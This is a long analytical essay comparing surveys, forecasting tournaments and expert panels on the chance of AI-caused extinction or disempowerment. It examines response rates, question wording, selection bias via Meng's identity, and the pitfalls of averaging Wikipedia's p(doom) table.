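In the 2022 round, 48% of the 559 people who answered the long-run question, or about 270 people, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median for the loss-of-control version was 10%, but only 162 people answered it. After this round, people often claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. "Half of respondents" would have been accurate, but extending the result to all AI researchers requires assuming that the people who ignored the invitation, more than four-fifths of those contacted, would have given the same answers.

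Scientific American describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on "researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity." Such a headline leaves out that the figure included disempowerment and was the median of widely differing answers.

Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but readers can also easily mistake the 5% for the share of researchers who are worried. IFLScience understated how worried respondents were on average by calling 5% the "mean prediction". The mean for that question was 16.2%.

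Journalists have exaggerated agreement as well. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% wanted society to give such research more priority than it does now, 22% wanted about the same, and 8% wanted less.

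## How other surveys' results depend on whom and what they ask

AI Impacts invited researchers to the ESPAI regardless of their views on AI risk, while other survey teams have invited only people who already work on it. These people give much higher estimates, and a high response rate does not correct for this selection.

### Surveys of people who work on the risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people in the field of long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to pass the survey to everyone there who worked on long-term AI topics. Forty-four people replied, or about 38%, two and a half times the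 response rate of the 2023 ESPAI.

Both questions were about how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been", but the stated cause differed. When the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research, the mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. When it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%.

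PauseAI's list gives a mean from this survey as the view of "AI Safety Researchers". The respondents came mostly from a handful of organisations, not from across the profession as that label suggests, and some worked on strategy or governance instead of technical safety. The survey also asked about a much broader outcome than extinction. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as drastic. One respondent put the risk from AI not doing what its deployers wanted at 50%, but said that a narrower reading of the question would lower this to about 15%. Another was unsure whether to include a wonderful future that might have been better still, and gave an answer in between.

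Answers also varied widely by employer. On the question about AI not doing what its deployers wanted, the five respondents who gave MIRI as their employer had a mean of 80%, while those from OpenAI had a mean of about 21%. Without the five MIRI respondents, the overall mean would have been about 35% instead of 40%. Nobody listed DeepMind, though 17 people didn't name an employer.

Another team surveyed 75 people in the same field in 2020. Respondents' mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. The team's definition included disasters caused by people misusing AI, so these figures should, if anything, have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower. Part of the difference probably comes from who took part. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The answer format may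 have mattered too. Bensinger let people enter any probability, while the 2020 respondents chose from a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

Bensinger's respondents also knew the survey's subject, because its title was "Existential risk from AI". Some had probably read the online argument that prompted it, in which he had defended a high estimate. Even so, the result fell short of his prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the risk from unsolved safety problems above 10%. On the question closest to that prediction, only 11 of 19 (58%) did, and he published the result anyway.

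The Centre for Effective Altruism holds the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, about the same as the mean of Wikipedia's table. Nine gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among researchers in the 2023 ESPAI.

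The Summit's question didn't mention AI, so its figure is not strictly a p(doom). One respondent said most of their estimate came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but wasn't sure disempowerment would make the future bad.

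The organisers warned that their respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserved dedicated attention. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for a shared outlook, given them memos by its leading advocates, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. A broader guest list might not have lowered the figures, because the groups that another critic named as outside the shared outlook included the people around MIRI and PauseAI, who are among the most worried.

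Even if the results had covered every guest at the Summit, they would have been no better a guide to opinion among AI researchers. The results are still useful for learning what people who work on existential risk believe. For that purpose, both surveys are better than a curated list because they include people who have never stated a figure in public.

### Asking researchers what worries them most

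O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London drew on a much broader pool of researchers and asked a very different question. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before peer review. The papers came from four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language) and had 165,226 authors in total. They picked 99,516 of these authors at random, emailed them in June 2024, and sent two reminders, without offering payment.

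This frame includes many people whom the ESPAI team would not have invited. Anyone who had posted a paper qualified, including scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and about 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was available only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

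Of the people invited to take O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 7.6% started it, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% as the response rate, while Grace uses the last figure, rounded to 4%, when comparing the survey with the 2023 ESPAI, which had a rate of 15%. Neither is a fair match for the ESPAI's figure, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. Counting only people who reached the end gives 5.3% for O'Donovan's survey and 14% for the ESPAI, which is still a large gap.

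The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 125 people, named existential risk. Even among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

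The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although the ESPAI question covers disempowerment as well as extinction. One answer under "safety" was that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which could easily come from someone with a high p(doom). All five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit on the share of answers about such subjects because some answers may be in more than one category. Not all of these answers describe a disaster. One under "advanced AI" reads, "I think the most interesting one is AGI." O'Donovan and colleagues do combine several categories when discussing how people use AI, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and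 uncritical use.

Still, 12% is a small minority, so the team's main finding stands that few researchers mention extinction when they answer in their own words. Tech Brew (2025) also reported that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. It noted that the respondents had answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

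None of this measures how likely researchers think extinction is. Suppose 1,000 researchers all believe there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood the world with misinformation. They might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. Nobody would then put existential risk first in answer to O'Donovan's question, while the median answer to the ESPAI's would be 5%, and both results would be correct.

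In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the London team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". But respondents could name only the concern that worried them most, and they may have had others. The team's paper says that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", which is much closer to what the survey found.

A third type of question, about both the risks and the benefits of AI, gives a different impression. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and grouped them by how much of each they saw. As O'Donovan and colleagues note, the largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw a lot of both. Among the public, 21% did. Bao's respondents could report high risks without ranking them, and those risks need not have included extinction, so the 41% does not show that AI scientists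 are much more alarmed than the 3.4% suggests.

### Whether to ask for a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They argue that the ESPAI treats researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, when being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. They also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They think asking for a percentage hides that uncertainty and the variety of opinion in the field. They see their own respondents' answers as evidence of what researchers worry about, not as predictions.

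This is a good reason not to treat the ESPAI's 5% median as a measurement of the danger, but it doesn't show that the median misreports what researchers believe. The claim about variety is also only partly right. A median by itself hides disagreement, but Grace and colleagues published how widely the answers varied as well.

A percentage doesn't show how firmly someone holds an opinion or what they have in mind. A researcher who has studied the subject for years and one who has never considered it can both enter 5%. Open answers show the difference much better. One of O'Donovan's respondents wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but did worry about people using far less capable AI for their own benefit. If asked for a p(doom), that person would have had to reduce this view to a small number.

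The other part of the objection is that the questions influence the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of the ESPAI's questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and that merely asking them promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He declined an invitation to the 2023 round after reading the questions. His refusal is also a clear case of a sceptic's views keeping him out of the results, though one case doesn't show how common this was.

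The ESPAI's own results partly support the objection, since mentioning loss of control doubled the median. Naming extinction must at least bring it to mind, and respondents who had never thought about it may feel that 0% would sound closed-minded. But they were free to enter 0%, and such steering can hardly explain why so many people gave 10% or more.

Open questions also steer people. O'Donovan's wording presupposes that something about AI worries the respondent, and only 1.4% replied that nothing did. It also allows just one worry, which probably favours harms already in the news in 2024 over a disaster that might never happen. The researchers sorting the answers then have to decide what counts as existential risk, whereas the ESPAI's respondents decided that for themselves.

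In AI Impacts' methods FAQ, Grace defends asking for probabilities by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing. When they decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully, they are already betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. She would treat the results as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis, not as numbers to act on directly.

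That is a reasonable case for asking about extinction, but not for asking only about it. A government that knew only the 5% median would not know that researchers more often worry about criminals, misinformation and jobs. One that knew only O'Donovan's 3.4% would probably greatly underestimate how likely researchers consider extinction. A survey team could get both kinds of information by asking O'Donovan's open question before mentioning extinction, and then asking the same people for a probability. The answers would show how many of the people who name misinformation also have a p(doom) of 10%.

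### Grace's criticisms of the London survey

Grace considers O'Donovan and colleagues' methods worse than the ESPAI's "in most relevant ways", despite their larger sample. Besides the response rate, she complains that they chose the survey population themselves in a way that wasn't transparent, seem to have excluded 20% of completed surveys, and report no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. She wrote this in October 2025. Their paper, published in March 2026, cites her FAQ in a footnote as "an interesting response" but doesn't answer it directly.

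The paper partly answers the complaint about transparency. The excluded surveys came from 1,058 people who had finished the questionnaire but hadn't clicked "yes" on the consent form. A university team could hardly have used their answers, and there is no obvious reason why people who missed a consent box should have unusual opinions about extinction. The paper also gives the categories and dates that define the sampling frame. But it doesn't explain why the team ended up with 43,325 papers when researchers posted far more in those four categories over the period, so the complaint is still partly justified.

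Her strongest point is about non-response bias. Grace and colleagues paid their respondents and looked up what kinds of people had not replied. O'Donovan and colleagues in London did neither. They accept that people who were interested in their questions are "unlikely to be perfectly representative" of AI researchers, but give readers no way to judge how unrepresentative those people are.

Even so, the bias would have to be extreme to overturn O'Donovan's main result. If researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk were only a third as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be 0.034 × 3 ÷ (0.034 × 3 + 0.966), or about 9.5%, and more than nine in ten researchers would still have named something else. Grace's survey, the ESPAI, has better methods, but its 5% median is more fragile because a much smaller difference in participation could bring it below 5%.

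### A survey about slowing down

By November 2026, the press was reporting researchers' answers to a question about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most powerful ("frontier") AI systems. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

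Converting that majority into a p(doom) would be a mistake. Yoshua Bengio finds even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, so someone who shares his view could want to slow down even if they think catastrophe is very unlikely. People with high estimates may oppose slowing down because they expect a less careful competitor to take the lead, as some of Jacob Coxon's former colleagues apparently do. A total for "slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a few months' delay with people who want a ban.

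The timing also matters, because the report appeared two months after Coxon's resignation set off weeks of coverage about extinction, and more than two years after O'Donovan's respondents gave their answers. Researchers may have become much more worried in between, but a majority on a new question can't show that. To measure the change, surveys would have to ask similar people the same question at both dates.

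| Survey | Sampling frame | Respondents and response rate | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bensinger, 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk, mostly at six organisations | 44 (38%) | Chance that the future is drastically less valuable because of too little safety research, or because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | Too little research: median 20%, mean 30%. AI not doing what its deployers want: median 30%, mean 40% |
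| Survey of AI risk researchers, 2020 | People at a wider range of organisations concerned with AI or existential risk | 75 | Chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | People attending the Summit | 59 who shared their answers | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
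| Bao and colleagues | Corresponding authors of published AI research | 2,352 (8%) | How much risk and benefit they see in AI | 41% see a lot of both |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted on arXiv | 4,260 analysed (4.3% of those invited) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% name existential risk |
| Survey reported by Sandle, November 2026 | AI researchers | — | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

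## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

Grace and colleagues, like O'Donovan and colleagues, recognise that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill. Tournament organisers can recruit people for that skill and can ask much more of every participant.

In the XPT, every question had a definition and a deadline. Anyone who expected AI to take control but keep billions of people alive had to leave that scenario out of their extinction forecast, even if they might have included it in a p(doom) given on a podcast. Participants wrote down and debated their reasons, and they could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

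### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Precise definitions and long debates may improve a forecast about extinction, but they don't show whether it was right. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. A 0.38% forecast of extinction implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and a 3% forecast implies 97%, so survival would favour the first by a factor of only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03.

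For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. There is some evidence that people who do this well also make accurate short-range forecasts. As Hadshar acknowledges, nobody knows whether they also make accurate forecasts about 2100.

The participants with the best reciprocal scores were also less worried. In the top fifth, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts, far below the medians for their whole groups. This is only weak evidence for the lower figures. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community that often discusses forecasts, so they may have known how the others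 would answer.

The organisers could score the short-range questions against actual outcomes. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Who took part in the XPT

The tournament grew out of a project by psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team, which invited volunteers through a public web form titled *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. To find experts, the organisers also contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise.

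The participants included 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. The other 89 were superforecasters. (Hadshar reverses the two totals, which must be a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) Most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The company Good Judgment adds others who do well on its public forecasting site.

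The XPT's experts applied to take part, and the organisers then chose among the applicants. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts are therefore a poor stand-in for the ordinary AI researchers in the ESPAI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

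The choice of forecasters matters too. In a separate exercise, 13 members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 25% and 0.38%.

The XPT had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers put both groups into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read a summary of another team's arguments.

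### Extinction and catastrophe

The organisers also asked about a less extreme outcome, a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the medians for both outcomes.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
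| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The 15 general experts on existential risk gave the highest median for AI extinction by 2100, 4.75%. Someone looking for a p(doom) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) could accurately quote figures ranging from 0.38% to 12%.

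The groups were small, so replacing a few participants could have shifted these medians. A 95% confidence interval for the median of 15 people runs roughly from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, and for 29 people from the ninth-lowest to the ninth-highest. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for experts on particular risks and five times for the general experts. If the intervals for AI extinction were about as wide, the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts would be too large to explain by chance.

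Such an interval covers only uncertainty about a group's median, not the enormous disagreement within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding any zeros. All but two of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near-certainty.

The superforecasters may have given low figures because they expected advanced AI to arrive late. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. When the organisers then told them to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people had given for AI extinction during the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%.

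Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimates if they assume AGI. But the follow-up question asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. During the tournament, superforecasters had already given a median of 1% for extinction from any cause, and experts on particular risks had given 6%, so assuming AGI may have changed their answers very little. In any case, superforecasters who assumed AGI still gave 1%, so late timelines can't explain most of the gap.

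In the teams' written summaries, sceptics also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. More worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places is much stronger against extinction than against the death of a tenth of humanity, which may be partly why the superforecasters' catastrophe figure was more than five times their extinction figure.

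When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even where their estimates of its risk were low.

### Whether discussion narrowed the gap

Karger and colleagues suggest that discussion changed so few minds because people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views and faced little risk of being proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

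Some participants offered more mundane explanations. One recalled that experts and superforecasters began to talk to each other only after months of work, when effort was flagging and nobody had to post in the forum any more. Another often waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came.

Better discussion may not have helped much, however. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a second attempt, which brought together 22 people. Some were very worried about AI and put the risk by 2100 at 25%, while others were sceptical and put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments, but they hardly converged. They also looked for events before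 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by about one percentage point.

The two groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a set of bad outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the population, at 40% over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics put it at 30%. A sceptic could therefore honestly give a p(doom) of 0.1% or 30%, depending on the deadline and on what counts as doom.

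### How examples of rare events changed the answers

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction by AI at 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk by completing "1 in X".

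The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The estimate for AI had fallen from 2% (1 in 50) by a factor of 600,000.

The institute changed the answer format and the examples together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also gives no reason to think the lower answers are more accurate, because a reminder of lightning strikes could lower estimates just as a percentage scale could raise them. But most of these people evidently had no particular probability in mind. They thought extinction was unlikely and chose a number that looked low on the scale they were given.

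Almost every figure in the lists and surveys is a percentage, so the same problem could affect all of them, though not equally. Someone who says 50% is unlikely to have meant one in a million. Low single-digit percentages are much more doubtful, including the ESPAI's median of 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject. A podcast guest asked for a p(doom) is also expected to reply with a percentage, and 0.02% would sound pedantic or dismissive. That may be one reason Wikipedia's table has so few figures between LeCun's 0.01% and 5%.

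An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among the XPT's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still be large. If the AI experts' estimates fell by a factor of 775, half the public's drop on a logarithmic scale, their 3% would become about 1 in 26,000. The format could also have contributed to the gap between experts and superforecasters, if superforecasters were more comfortable entering small fractions of a percent. In the 2024 interview, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

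### LEAP

LEAP, the institute's newer project, has surveyed a standing panel every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts, whom the institute chose because policymakers were likely to consult them. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

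Many LEAP experts are prominent, like the people on curated lists, but they did not need to have said anything about doom to be chosen. Arvind Narayanan, who considers extinction probabilities too unreliable to guide policy, co-wrote the report. His involvement is consistent with that view because LEAP mostly asks about things that people will be able to check, such as how much electricity AI uses in 2030.

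The summary of LEAP's first three waves and the institute's account of Wave 8, from April and May 2026, report no question about extinction or catastrophe, so they contain no p(doom) to compare with the lists or the XPT. The closest results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) concern how much AI will matter and whether its effects will be good. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as the rise of humans, the top level of a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. Superforecasters gave 8.5%. Over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42% of the public. Like the ESPAI's optimists, people who expect a positive effect may still have a substantial p(doom).

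Experts and superforecasters moved closer together on AI's importance between 2025 and 2026. Among those who answered in both years, the average level they expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, roughly halving the gap. Events during the nine months between surveys may have brought the groups closer, which months of argument in the XPT did not do, though the XPT question was harder.

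Superforecasters also seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. In LEAP's Wave 8, their median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and their median date if it did arrive was 2047. These imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, compared with 13% by 2070 in the XPT. LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it covers only non-physical work, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change. Given this shift, the XPT's 0.38% may well be out of date too.

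#### A share of votes reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at that date, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as experts seeing a 23% chance of it.

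*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised a question about scenarios for AI progress and the way the institute reported the answers. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress than this had no scenario to choose, and the critic feared that setting the minimum so high would raise everyone's expectations. A co-author of the report replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, which allowed panellists who expected slower progress to choose the slow one, and that some people thought the world had already reached the slow scenario.

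The objection to the reporting was stronger. Suppose all the panellists were certain that 23% of them would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. They would all answer 23%, although they saw no chance of a majority choosing it. The 23% would be the probability of rapid progress only if the panellists expected to agree unanimously in 2030 on which scenario had occurred, and answered with the average of the possible vote shares.

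The institute's author at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, but by 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A copy of the original report, with its "23% chance", is still online. In Wave 8, the institute avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists.

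## Why the average of a list misstates expert opinion

Wikipedia's editors list people's p(doom) figures without averaging them. The average of those figures is about 36%, compared with a mean of 14.4% among the AI researchers who answered the 100-year question in the 2023 ESPAI. The 36% is a poor measure of AI experts' opinion, and averaging the list differently would not produce a good one.

### Averaging Wikipedia's table

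Of the 39 entries in the table of 5 December 2026, 16 are single percentages, 14 are ranges, and nine are limits such as "<1%" or ">80%". As before, we can use the midpoint of each range and the stated number for each limit. We use 10–20% for Hinton. We exclude Altman and Hassabis because their entries, ">0%", give no usable number.

That leaves 37 entries, which add up to 1,341 percentage points. The mean is 36.2%. The median is 20%, which is Bengio's entry. Other reasonable rules give quite different results:

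| Choice | Entries | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules above | 37 | 36% | 20% |
| Count Altman and Hassabis as 0% | 39 | 34% | 17.5% |
| Low end of every range | 37 | 31% | 10% |
| High end of every range | 37 | 41% | 25% |
| Hinton at 50% | 37 | 37% | 27.5% |
| Leave out the four entries at 90% or more | 33 | 29% | 15% |
| Leave out the four entries at 1% or less | 33 | 41% | 27.5% |
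| Only people whose main occupation is AI research, including safety | 11 | 49% | 50% |
| Only AI researchers who made their names outside safety | 4 | 30% | 17.5% |
| Leave out safety researchers and heads of organisations concerned with AI risk | 24 | 18% | 11% |

Using the high end of each range instead of the low end raises the mean by ten points. Much of that comes from Karnofsky and Leike, who are both listed at 10–90% and so together add 160 points to the total. Entries that give only a limit can vary even more. Hubinger's ">10%", for example, could mean 11% or 99%. If every entry could take any value its wording permits, and Altman and Hassabis were included again, the mean could be anywhere from about 30% to 48%.

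The median is less sensitive than the mean to extreme entries, but ordinary edits can still change it. In March 2026, Wikipedia still listed Bengio at 50% by mistake. If nobody had corrected that entry, the median of the December table would be 27.5% instead of 20%.

Restricting the table to researchers raises the mean to 49%, further from the ESPAI's mean, because seven of the 11 researchers work on safety. Leaving out everyone in the full table who works on AI risk lowers the mean to 18%, not far from the ESPAI's. That is probably a coincidence, because the 24 people who remain include journalists, investors and a live streamer, and hardly any of them publish AI research.

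Treating the 37 people as a random sample would give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 47%. That interval would be misleading because it accounts only for random sampling error, and these people were not chosen at random.

### Meng's identity

How far off is an average likely to be when the people in it are not a random sample? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact answer. The difference between the mean of a sample and the mean of the whole population is

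error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, a measure of how widely people differ. The correlation between a person's opinion and whether they are in the sample is ρ. If people with high estimates are more likely to be included, ρ is positive and the sample mean is too high. If inclusion is unrelated to opinion, ρ is close to zero.

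To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else in the population. The error of the sample mean equals the covariance between R and opinion, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f turns that into √((1 − f)/f), which gives the formula. The derivation doesn't depend on how the sample was chosen, so the formula applies to both a random survey and a list that volunteers compiled.

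Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny. Meng shows that under simple random sampling, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. In a field of 20,000 people, ρ would typically be about 0.007, positive or negative. A compiler who picks people some other way has no assurance that ρ will be this small.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate mean. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives this as roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, ρ was only about −0.005. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million voters, 1% of the US electorate, would be no more accurate than those of about 400 randomly chosen voters who all replied truthfully.

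### A list of 37 and a survey of 2,778

Suppose there are 20,000 AI researchers, about the number whose email addresses AI Impacts found in 2023. Suppose also that σ is 20 percentage points, slightly below the 22 to 26 points that Grace and colleagues found for their three extinction questions, and that ρ is 0.05 for both a list and a survey.

| | List | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People included | 37 | 2,778 |
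| Fraction of the population (f) | 0.185% | 13.9% |
| √((1 − f)/f) | 23.2 | 2.49 |
| Error of the mean | 23 points | 2.5 points |
| Effective sample size | 0.7 | 65 |

The mean of the list is 23 points too high. Its effective sample size is below one, which means that the list is a slightly worse estimate of the whole field's mean than the answer of one researcher chosen at random. That answer would typically be off by 20 points.

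The survey is far more accurate than the list, but its 2,778 responses are only as accurate as a random sample of 65 people. Its margin of error, calculated in the usual way, would be under one percentage point, so the true mean would lie well outside it. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, and predicts that the true value will fall outside a large sample's confidence interval whenever people's opinions affect whether they take part.

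Only 655 of the ESPAI's respondents answered the 100-year question, but this hardly changes the comparison. The software chose them at random from the participants, so their answers would have the same 2.5-point bias, plus less than a point of sampling error.

The same formula can also be solved for ρ. If the ESPAI's mean of 14.4% were the field's true mean, and Wikipedia's 37 people all belonged to the field and had answered the same question, a ρ of about 0.04 would be enough to explain the list's mean of 36%.

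### How far to trust the example

Nobody knows the value of ρ for either source. Meng points out that it can't be calculated from the sample alone, because that requires comparing the people in the sample with those left out. Researchers can calculate it only when they learn the true answer some other way, as they did from the official result of the 2016 election. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how another team used government records of COVID-19 vaccinations to check survey results. There is no such independent source for AI researchers' p(doom).

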